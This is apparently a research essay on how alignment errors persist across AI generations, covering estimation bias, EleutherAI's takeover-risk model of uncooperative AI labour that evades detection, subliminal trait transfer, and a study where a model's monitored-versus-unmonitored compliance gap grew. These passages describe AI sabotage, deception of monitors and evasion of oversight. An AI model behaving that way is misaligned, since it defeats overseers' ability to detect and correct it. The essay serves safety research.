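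If observability, O, can change in any way, the audit results determine almost nothing. Without false alarms, the measured error is only a lower bound on the true error, because any higher error also fits the data for some value of O.

### Traits that nobody tests

Suppose researchers measure one trait, whose error stays at 0.2, while an unmeasured fault starts at 1% and grows by half in every generation. If the fault doesn't affect the measured trait, its retention and starting level don't appear in the equation for that trait's error. The fault reaches 58% after ten generations, but the measured series is the same as it would be without the fault.

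A hidden fault shows up in the data only if it affects something that researchers measure. Suppose a fault of strength h raises the next generation's measured error by a·h, where a is the effect per unit of strength. The data can then fix only the product a·h, not a or h separately. An unexplained rise of one percentage point could come from h = 10% and a = 0.1, or from h = 50% and a = 0.02.

Preston and colleagues warn against ignoring a trait that has no effect on present data, because a parameter that makes no difference to the data used for fitting can become critical when the model predicts behaviour in new conditions. For example, a tendency to misuse passwords does no harm while an AI model has access to none, but it could matter a great deal once a successor has the same tendency and wider permissions.

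### Models that nobody releases

Developers test models before release and hold back some that do badly. The public history is therefore a selected sample, and selection can make r look smaller than it is.

Suppose that r = 0.9 and b = 0.02, that chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a developer releases only models with an error below 0.25. Two parents with errors of 0.10 and 0.24 are both released. Before the developer rejects any, their successors have average errors of 0.11 and 0.236. Nearly all of the better parent's successors are released, so their average stays at 0.11. Only about 61% of the worse parent's successors are released, and those have an average error of about 0.205. The gap shrinks from 0.14 between the parents to 0.095 between their released successors, so someone who saw only released models would estimate r at 0.68.

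Selection also makes published scores look better than the models' true performance. If four candidate models all have a true error of 0.2 and the test has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest measured error will average about 0.18, or about 0.17 with ten candidates. A developer who trains more candidates each year would appear to make steady progress even if the models never improved.

An unreleased model can still write training data or code for the next model, so one step between released models may include two actual steps. If r = 0.9 at each actual step, the apparent retention between the released models is 0.81.

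Studying more released models would not remove these biases. The developer would have to publish the test scores of the rejected models, or at least the pass mark and the number that failed. With those figures, researchers could correct the estimate if they also knew roughly how the errors vary between training runs.

### Too few generations

Even when r is identifiable, a short history gives a poor estimate, and the estimate is too low on average. The usual method is to plot each generation's error against its predecessor's and take the slope of the best-fitting line. Marriott and Pope, in *Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelations* (1954), and Kendall, in *Note on Bias in the Estimation of Autocorrelation* (1954), found that for a single series with T steps the average estimate differs from the true r by about

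−(1 + 3r)/T

For r = 0.9 and ten steps, the bias is −3.7/10 = −0.37, so the expected estimate is 0.53. Someone who took 0.53 as the true value would conclude that 0.2% of an initial difference remains after ten generations, when the true figure is 35%.

The bias arises because the same few points determine both r and the fixed point. When r is high, a lineage can stay above or below its fixed point for many generations. The fitted line places the fixed point near the middle of the observed errors, so the lineage seems to return to it quickly. *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias* (van Giersbergen, 2004) separates the bias formula into two parts. The bias would be −2r/T even if researchers knew the fixed point, and having to estimate it adds −(1 + r)/T.

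Kiviet and Phillips (2009) checked the formula with 500,000 simulated series per case in *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias*. The table gives the average estimates their results imply for lineages already fluctuating around a fixed point.

| True r | Average estimate, 10 steps | Average estimate, 25 steps | Average estimate, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
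| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With ten steps, the average estimate is nearly the same for lineages with r = 0.9 and r = 0.99, even though a disturbance takes about seven generations to shrink by half in the first and about 69 in the second.

Allowing for steady progress in developers' methods makes the bias worse. Van Giersbergen shows that adding a straight-line trend to the model doubles the second part of the formula, which lowers the expected estimate for r = 0.9 and ten steps to 0.34. In Kiviet and Phillips' simulations of such a model, the average estimate was lower still, about 0.25. But leaving out a real trend can push the estimate of r too high, because a steady fall in b makes successive errors resemble each other.

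Researchers can correct for the bias by solving the formula for r. An estimate of 0.53 from ten steps becomes (10 × 0.53 + 1)/(10 − 3) = 0.9. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because it multiplies the random error by 10/7. It also assumes that r is below 1. Kendall doubted the formula for values close to 1, and Le Breton and Pham had to treat r = 1 and larger values separately. Lineages that amplify their faults have r above 1.

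The problem is smaller for a lineage that starts far from its fixed point, because the long return makes r easier to estimate. Experimenters can create such a lineage by choosing an extreme first parent, or avoid the problem by comparing paired chains, but nobody can arrange such a start for the history of a commercial model.

Short histories, selection and noisy scores bias estimates of r downward, but lasting differences between companies can bias them upward, so a published estimate is not a lower bound on r.

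### The fullest calibration so far

EleutherAI has made the most complete attempt to give a succession model real numbers. Its model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative part. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee. Both tend to produce more of their own kind. The model has three central quantities:

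- Leakage is the share of work by people or cooperative AI that accidentally produces uncooperative AI.
- Self-propagation is how effectively uncooperative labour reproduces itself, relative to cooperative labour. A value of 1 means equally well.
- Observability has the same meaning as before, but developers have fixed only part of what they have detected, and only the fixed part holds uncooperative labour back.

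Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, k leakage, s self-propagation and f the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed. Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative share of new labour is approximately

(1 − f)·(k·(1 − q) + s·q) = (1 − f)(s − k)·q + (1 − f)·k

This is the recursion with repair, where r = s − k, b = k and c = f. (The full model also counts work that safety filters destroy.) EleutherAI's central values are s = 1, k = 0.062 and, at present, f = 0.28. If f stayed at 0.28, the uncooperative share in the full equations would settle at about 16%. It settles at about 25% instead because uncooperative labour also develops ways to evade detection, which lower observability from 50% to about 34% and f to about 0.19.

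EleutherAI's central forecast is a share above 10%, which it treats as high-risk. The forecast depends on both measurements and assumptions.

| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Observed uncooperative share | 2.5% | Measurements of deception and sabotage |
| Half-life of known faults | 4 months | Scores read from Anthropic's audits |
| Observability today | 50% | Judgement, within a range of 30% to 90% |
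| True uncooperative share today | 5% | Observed share divided by observability |
| Change in that share | None | Assumed equilibrium |
| Leakage from human work | 0.062 | Calculated from the rows above and self-propagation |
| Leakage from AI work | 0.062 | Assumed equal to human leakage |
| Self-propagation | 1 | Assumed as a starting point |
| Long-run observability if AI labour stays cooperative | 50% | Assumed equal to today's |
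| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement |

Even the measurements only partly match the quantities in the model. The deception rates come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, few of which concern AI development. The sabotage rates, 2% to 3% for Google DeepMind's Gemini models, come from simulated coding and research tasks, and they fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios. EleutherAI concludes that the observed rate is between 1% and 5%.

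Changing the observed rate from 1% to 5% is enough to reverse the forecast. EleutherAI calculates leakage as the value that would keep the true uncooperative share steady at 5%. With everything else at its central value, an observed rate of 1% gives leakage of about 0.024, and a rate of 5% gives about 0.12. According to EleutherAI, leakage from AI work below about 0.03 would keep the uncooperative share under 10% in the long run.

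The assumption of equilibrium matters less. If misbehaviour is falling as fast as OpenAI's deception rates suggest, the formula gives leakage of about 0.05 instead of 0.06. (EleutherAI's summary gives 0.062 to 0.083 for the same range of trends, which its published formula and central values don't reproduce.)

### Different futures from the same present

Present data do very little to fix the two most important assumptions, which concern self-propagation and leakage from AI work. EleutherAI estimates that AI assistance currently speeds up AI developers by only about 20%, so human labour in its model is five times AI labour. Uncooperative AI then supplies less than 1% of all the work. Even when self-propagation is set to 1, it accounts for only about 12% of new uncooperative labour, and leakage accounts for the rest.

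The leakage formula therefore gives almost the same answer whatever self-propagation is: 0.069 if uncooperative labour doesn't reproduce at all, 0.061 if self-propagation is 1 and 0.058 if it is 1.35. The present data fit each of these pairs of leakage and self-propagation values equally well. But if AI did all the work and 5% of it was uncooperative, self-propagation would account for almost half of new uncooperative labour. EleutherAI finds that reducing self-propagation to 0.7 would cut the long-run share to about 10%. The companion essay reports that raising self-propagation by only 3% to 4% turns the central case into a full takeover.

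Present-day data can't fix leakage from AI work either. Total leakage today is 0.95 × AI leakage + 5 × human leakage, where 0.95 is the cooperative share of AI labour, so a small change in human leakage can offset a large change in AI leakage. The three rows below produce the same total and therefore the same present state. The long-run shares come from solving EleutherAI's equations with self-propagation set to 1.

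| Leakage from AI work | Leakage from human work | Observed share today | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.069 | 2.5% | about 7% |
| 0.062 | 0.062 | 2.5% | about 25% |
| 0.12 | 0.051 | 2.5% | 100% |

All three values for human leakage lie within the range that EleutherAI considers plausible. More data about present models would narrow the estimate of total leakage without separating the two kinds. A laboratory might separate them by comparing otherwise similar projects in which AI does different shares of the work, if it could find such projects.

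Low observability could also mean that the present situation is much worse than it appears. EleutherAI constructs an example in which nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative and observability is only about 7%, which again gives an observed rate of roughly 2.5%. It doesn't consider this plausible, because 7% is far below its lower limit of 30% for observability.

The model also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, although EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* says present uncooperative behaviour is almost all leakage. EleutherAI expects misbehaviour to become better at reproducing itself and uses today's total as a rough stand-in for that future. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The companion essay places little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, mainly because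 leakage and self-propagation are so poorly known.

### What observation can still predict

Observation is still useful when some parameters can't be identified. To see how much it helps, EleutherAI drew 900 sets of parameters from the ranges it considered plausible and calculated the future path for each. It called a path good if the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run, which happened in 35% of cases. It then checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level at two later points.

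| When | Chance of a good outcome if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Chance if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The warning works because new uncooperative labour has to operate for a while before it can develop new ways of evading detection. At first, its evasion also makes detection only slightly harder than growing, more complex AI systems already make it. At the central value, leakage alone can't push the uncooperative share much above 5%, so a bad path requires uncooperative labour to multiply, which usually bends the observed rate upwards.

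The signal is still weak at the earlier point. Judging by the percentages, only about a fifth of all paths have a reassuring reading when AI labour equals human labour. About two thirds of the good paths have a reading above today's level, so a policy that treated every rise as proof of danger would often be wrong.

In this model, an observer can sometimes rule out a good outcome but cannot rule out a bad one. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. But by the time AI labour equals human labour, a third of all sampled paths differ from every good path by more than one percentage point in observed misbehaviour.

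These probabilities also depend on the ranges EleutherAI chose. It drew self-propagation values from between 0.85 and 1.35, a range that excludes the 0.7 that would rescue the central path. The companion essay puts present self-propagation at "almost none". Extending the range lower would raise the 35%, but letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time lowers it to between 20% and 29%, because a brief period that favours uncooperative AI does more harm than a brief period against it does good.

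### Which design determines which parameter

Re-scoring old models with each new audit, as EleutherAI proposes, would show how much the original audits missed and so narrow the range for total leakage. It would not separate inheritance from repair, because it only changes how researchers examine a model. Separating the two requires an experiment that varies the parent or leaves out the repair.

The table assumes unlimited data and constant r and b. In the two columns for experimental chains, the researchers carry out no repair.

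| Parameter | One chain | Paired chains with different first parents | Release history | Release history with re-scored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, r | Yes, if it starts away from its fixed point and O is constant | Yes, if O is constant and the same for both chains | Only (1 − c)r, if O is constant and no models are missing | Only (1 − c)r, if no models are missing; O may change |
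| Fresh error, b | Only O·b | Only O·b | Only O·(1 − c)b | Only (1 − c)b, once old models' scores level off |
| Share repaired, c | Zero by design | Zero by design | No | No |
| Observability, O | No | No | No | Yes for old models, after a delay |
| Traits outside every audit | No | No | No | Only if a later audit covers them |

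## Do the estimates hold for AI systems that build their successors?

The estimates apply only partly to AI systems that build their successors. Most measured values of r come from small models that passed on text or numbers under a single training recipe. An AI system that builds its successor would also choose the recipe, and the successor would learn from many other models too. The biggest difference is that a parent that designs the training can change the developer's contribution, u, as well as what its own outputs pass on.

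### Low-rank adapters

The owl chain and many other studies of subliminal learning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes those weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

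The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The untrained model did so in 8.9% of answers. In the second row, the system prompt names Claude instead of Qwen.

| System prompt in training and testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Qwen (the default) | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% | 10.3% |
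| Names Claude | 46.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 67.2% | 42.1% | 14.4% |

Assuming that the teacher always named wolves and that an ordinary teacher's numbers would have had no effect, r under the default prompt was about 0.13 at rank 8 and 0.46 at rank 32. The best rank also depends on the trait. It was 8 for cats and 64 for owls. Vo and colleagues ran the owl chain at rank 16, so a chain at another rank might have lost more or less of the preference.

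Blank and colleagues also found that preferences passed on only under low-rank training, but they don't regard the effect as a mere artifact. Students with all their weights trained still learned the teacher's internal direction, though more weakly and less consistently. Transmission also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Plain gradient descent failed to transmit the direction because a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed it, but Adam, which rescales the update for each parameter, transmitted it.

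The two groups therefore agree on the behaviour and differ mainly on what to call it. The owl chain's r is probably too high for this channel when a laboratory trains all of a new model's weights.

Experiments by Nief and colleagues indicate that the owl preference likely vanished without the default prompt because it depended mostly on the word "Qwen" in that prompt. When they switched the adapter off only at that word, students showed very little of their teacher's preference. Switching it on only at that word restored most of the effect.

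### Shared base models and the text that carries a trait

A successor often starts from different weights than its parent, and number sequences transmit traits poorly in that case. To see why, Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's internal direction for a trait helped it predict numbers generated by a teacher with that trait. It helped when the teacher was a copy of the same model, but when OLMo predicted Qwen's numbers, OLMo's direction for the same trait made the predictions worse. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

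Ordinary language may not have this limitation. Vo and colleagues report that Aden-Ali and colleagues, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), transmitted a trait between different architectures through natural-language text, and suggested that earlier attempts mostly failed partly because they used numbers. Liu and colleagues also cite transfer between model families through filtered records of agents' work. The swaps between Gemini models with different starting weights are consistent with these findings.

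The owl chain could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much alignment real successors retain. Its adapters favour transfer, but its number data omit most of what a real successor would train on. No measurements so far show which effect is larger.

A replication in open models found that transfer varied widely even with the same recipe. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested preferences for animals, actors and politicians in three models, always at rank 8. Transfer was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students of a teacher that loved Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control students. But when the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named that animal less often than the control students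 did, which makes r negative.

Ministral's result might reflect the choice of rank rather than immunity, since some preferences in Nief and colleagues' experiments hardly passed at rank 8 but passed well at rank 64. The task also mattered. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and one-digit numbers transmitted them better than three-digit numbers. The researchers had expected longer numbers to work better because shorter ones leave less room for a hidden signal.

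### When the parent designs the training

In a distillation chain, the parent only supplies data. An AI system that does research may also write the training tasks, the graders and the code. *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent and whether the standard for judging improvement has a basis outside the agent. In the distillation experiments, people ran the training and set the tests, so the mechanism and the basis for the standard were both outside the agent.

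To put the designer's role into the recursion, let part of the developer's contribution depend on the parent's alignment: u = u₀ + w·s(n). Here u₀ is what people contribute whatever the parent is like, and w is the strength of the parent's effect as a designer. Then

s(n+1) = (r + w)·s(n) + u₀

Suppose that r = 0.3 and that alignment training adds 0.6 when the parent is perfectly aligned.

| How much of the training depends on the parent | w | u₀ | Total retention, r + w | Long-run error |
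|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

A distillation experiment would measure 0.3 in every row, even though the last lineage loses a tenth of its remaining alignment at each generation and nothing from outside replaces it. The table assumes that a half-aligned parent does half as much good as a fully aligned one. That may be too pessimistic, because a slightly misaligned researcher might do the job perfectly well, or too optimistic, because it might sabotage the work.

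Measuring w would require giving the same design job to models that differ only in their alignment. An experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is a step towards this because it separates design from data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods to reduce a fault, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. A monitor rejected any method whose training data came from the agents, a frontier model or a larger model, so the agents influenced the trained models only by designing their training.

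For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The best methods also outscored experienced researchers' ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted any. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

This is good evidence that an AI designer can add to u when success is measured on outside benchmarks. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so the breadth of the benchmarks matters. But the experiment can't be used to determine w, because the same model did all the designing.

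*SIGMA* (2026) relies less on an outside standard, because one model writes its own training tasks, grading rubrics and rewards, and humans provide only a behaviour specification and a list of subject areas. The model's alignment improved broadly, even on tests unlike its training. But if the model misreads the specification, the tasks and the grades could share the mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* adds that a revised improvement process may relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the previous version.

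### When the parent edits the specification

Even in *SIGMA*, people wrote the specification, whereas Naam let models edit their own. Every model tested strengthened the rules on honesty and protection from harm, and added rules that put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it.

The edit's effect on the alignment error depends on whose intentions define the error. Many people would call the edit an improvement, but it raises e if the company wrote the original documents and still stands by them. A succession model needs a fixed target, because the errors of successive generations are hard to compare when a parent rewrites the target.

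The edits could have large effects on a successor. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

Combining the two experiments would give a first estimate of how much passes by this route. Two parent models with different values would edit the same specification, and researchers would train identical base models on the two versions. If the successors then edited the specification themselves, researchers could see whether the versions converge or drift apart along the chain.

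### Training that spreads to other situations

A designer can train a successor in only some situations and must rely on generalisation for the rest. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Training for Alignment* and list recursive self-improvement as one application. In their model, a principal chooses the situations in which to train an agent and the actions to prescribe there. The agent obeys its training in those situations and acts on its own bias elsewhere. Training shifts that bias to a compromise that minimises a weighted average of the agent's losses under its old and new biases.

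Suppose the agent's bias is 10, training covers half of all situations, and training moves the bias in the other half to the midpoint between its old value and the trained action. If the principal prescribes the ideal action, 0, the bias in the other half falls to 5 and the average squared error is 12.5. If it prescribes −2, that bias falls to 4 and the average squared error is 10, so overshooting is better here. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training generally over-corrects in this way, but that a more pessimistic principal may do better to under-correct or not to train at all.

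Suppose two AI parents replace the principal, one prescribing 0 and the other mistakenly prescribing 4. In trained situations, their successors act at 0 and 4, so r is 1. In untrained situations, the successors' biases are 5 and 7, so r is 0.5. An experimenter who tested only trained situations would overestimate how much of the parents' difference persists elsewhere, and would also miss the bias of 5 that both successors have left over from before training.

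Gao and Wolitzky use "corrigibility" to mean having preferences that change easily, which is narrower than Christiano's sense of helping people correct mistakes. They find that corrigibility benefits a principal who knows which biases are possible, provided that full alignment is one of them, but that it can otherwise do harm. In the example, a successor whose bias moved all the way to the trained action would take on the second parent's whole mistake in every situation.

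Language models generalise in broadly this way, though unevenly. OpenAI researchers note that training a model to write insecure code can also make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated areas, and they investigate whether good traits can spread as widely. Traits also differ in how well they survive later training that does not oppose them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that had learned to prefer cheese and to favour America went through further reinforcement learning. After the control runs, which used harmless prompts, they still showed the cheese preference 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but the pro-America preference only 18.8% to 89.0%.

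### Many parents

A distillation chain gives every model one parent, while real models learn from many. If k parents contribute equally, the recursion becomes

e(n+1) = (r/k)·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) + b

With r = 0.9 and ten parents, a flaw in one parent passes on at a rate of 0.09, while a flaw that all ten share still passes on at 0.9. A single-parent chain therefore overstates the inheritance of an isolated flaw but not of a shared one. Models trained on much of the same web text could easily share flaws.

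The formula averages the parents, which doesn't suit every trait. In the Gemini experiments, blackmail seemed to need fewer of the flawed teacher's answers than date confusion did. If one flawed parent is enough, and each of ten parents has an independent 5% chance of having the flaw, the successor has about a 40% chance of acquiring it. By contrast, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal transfer through numbers usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, so a parent that supplied only a little of the data might pass on nothing that way.

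Older ancestors can contribute directly too, because their text stays on the web and in companies' training sets. Suppose that a model inherits 0.5 of its parent's error and 0.4 of its grandparent's:

e(n+1) = 0.5·e(n) + 0.4·e(n−1) + b

An experiment that swapped only the parent would give r = 0.5, which implies that 0.1% of a difference remains after ten generations. In fact, 33% remains. The difference falls to 50% in the first successor, then rises to 65% in the second. Even if developers completely repaired the first successor, 40% of the original difference would return in the second. The examples mentioning goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data may have had this kind of effect.

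A model inherits some of its alignment from earlier models that can't be identified. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that discussion of AI in pretraining text, from science fiction to safety research, shifts a model's alignment, and that the shift persists through post-training. As models write more of the web, they will write more of this text, but experiments that swap teachers will include its influence in b.

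### Thirty generations

Small errors in r matter little over one generation but compound over many. If r = 0.98 and nothing renews the trait, 55% of it remains after thirty generations. If r could be 0.02 higher or lower, the amount remaining could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

To predict the thirty-generation figure to within five percentage points, researchers would need to know r to within about 0.003. In the earlier example of two parents and two successors, 10,000 questions per model gave a margin of about ±0.04. Reaching 0.003 from a single step would take well over a million questions per model, even if training runs never differed by chance.

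Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the average r. If r averages exactly 0.98 but varies independently by about 0.02 from one generation to the next, high and low values largely cancel, and the share left after thirty generations lies between 48% and 61% about two times in three. A slow trend has a larger effect. If r starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.001 per generation, only 35% remains after thirty generations, and measurements of the first few would be unlikely to reveal the decline. A trend is plausible when each generation is more capable than the last and takes over more of the design work.

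The exact retention rate, r, matters much less if developers repair the trait after each generation. If they restored half of whatever was missing each time, the trait would settle at 96%, 98% or 100% of full strength for r = 0.96, 0.98 or 1. A forecast for such a lineage depends mainly on whether the repair continues and stays independent of the model being repaired.

### What rough estimates can still do

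The case for using the estimates is strongest for questions that don't need a precise r. If r is between 0.96 and 1, between 82% and 100% of a trait remains after five generations, so an unwanted trait will not fade away by itself in that time. Such bounds are most useful to a developer planning the next few models with a familiar training recipe.

Comparing training procedures is even easier, because it only requires knowing which works better. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a student from moving too far along the internal direction associated with a trait. The penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% in students of a malicious teacher, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. That is a good reason to try it elsewhere, even if both percentages would be different in a larger model.

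However, the ranking of two procedures can reverse from one trait to another. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a rank-8 adapter transmitted a liking for cats better than a rank-64 adapter did, but the reverse was true for eagles. A developer who chose the safer rank by testing only one of these traits could have made the other worse. Developers therefore need to check the ranking on several traits, and on the model in question where possible.

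Estimates could also give early warning by showing when a lineage departs from its usual pattern. *SAHOO* (2026) combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a model's outputs into a single drift index, and sets bounds on when further cycles of self-improvement become risky. In tests on three types of task, the models' outputs improved while their measured alignment stayed stable.

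A system of this kind can fail when a parent's misalignment is strategic. *Training Natural Schemers* (Krakovna, 2026) started with a version of the open model Kimi K2.6 that had traits which could plausibly arise in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model only for good work and for complying with a policy. The gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance grew during training, although the reward did not favour such a gap. A drift index computed only from monitored behaviour could stay flat throughout. The slow decay of an owl preference would also be a poor guide to a trait that training amplifies.
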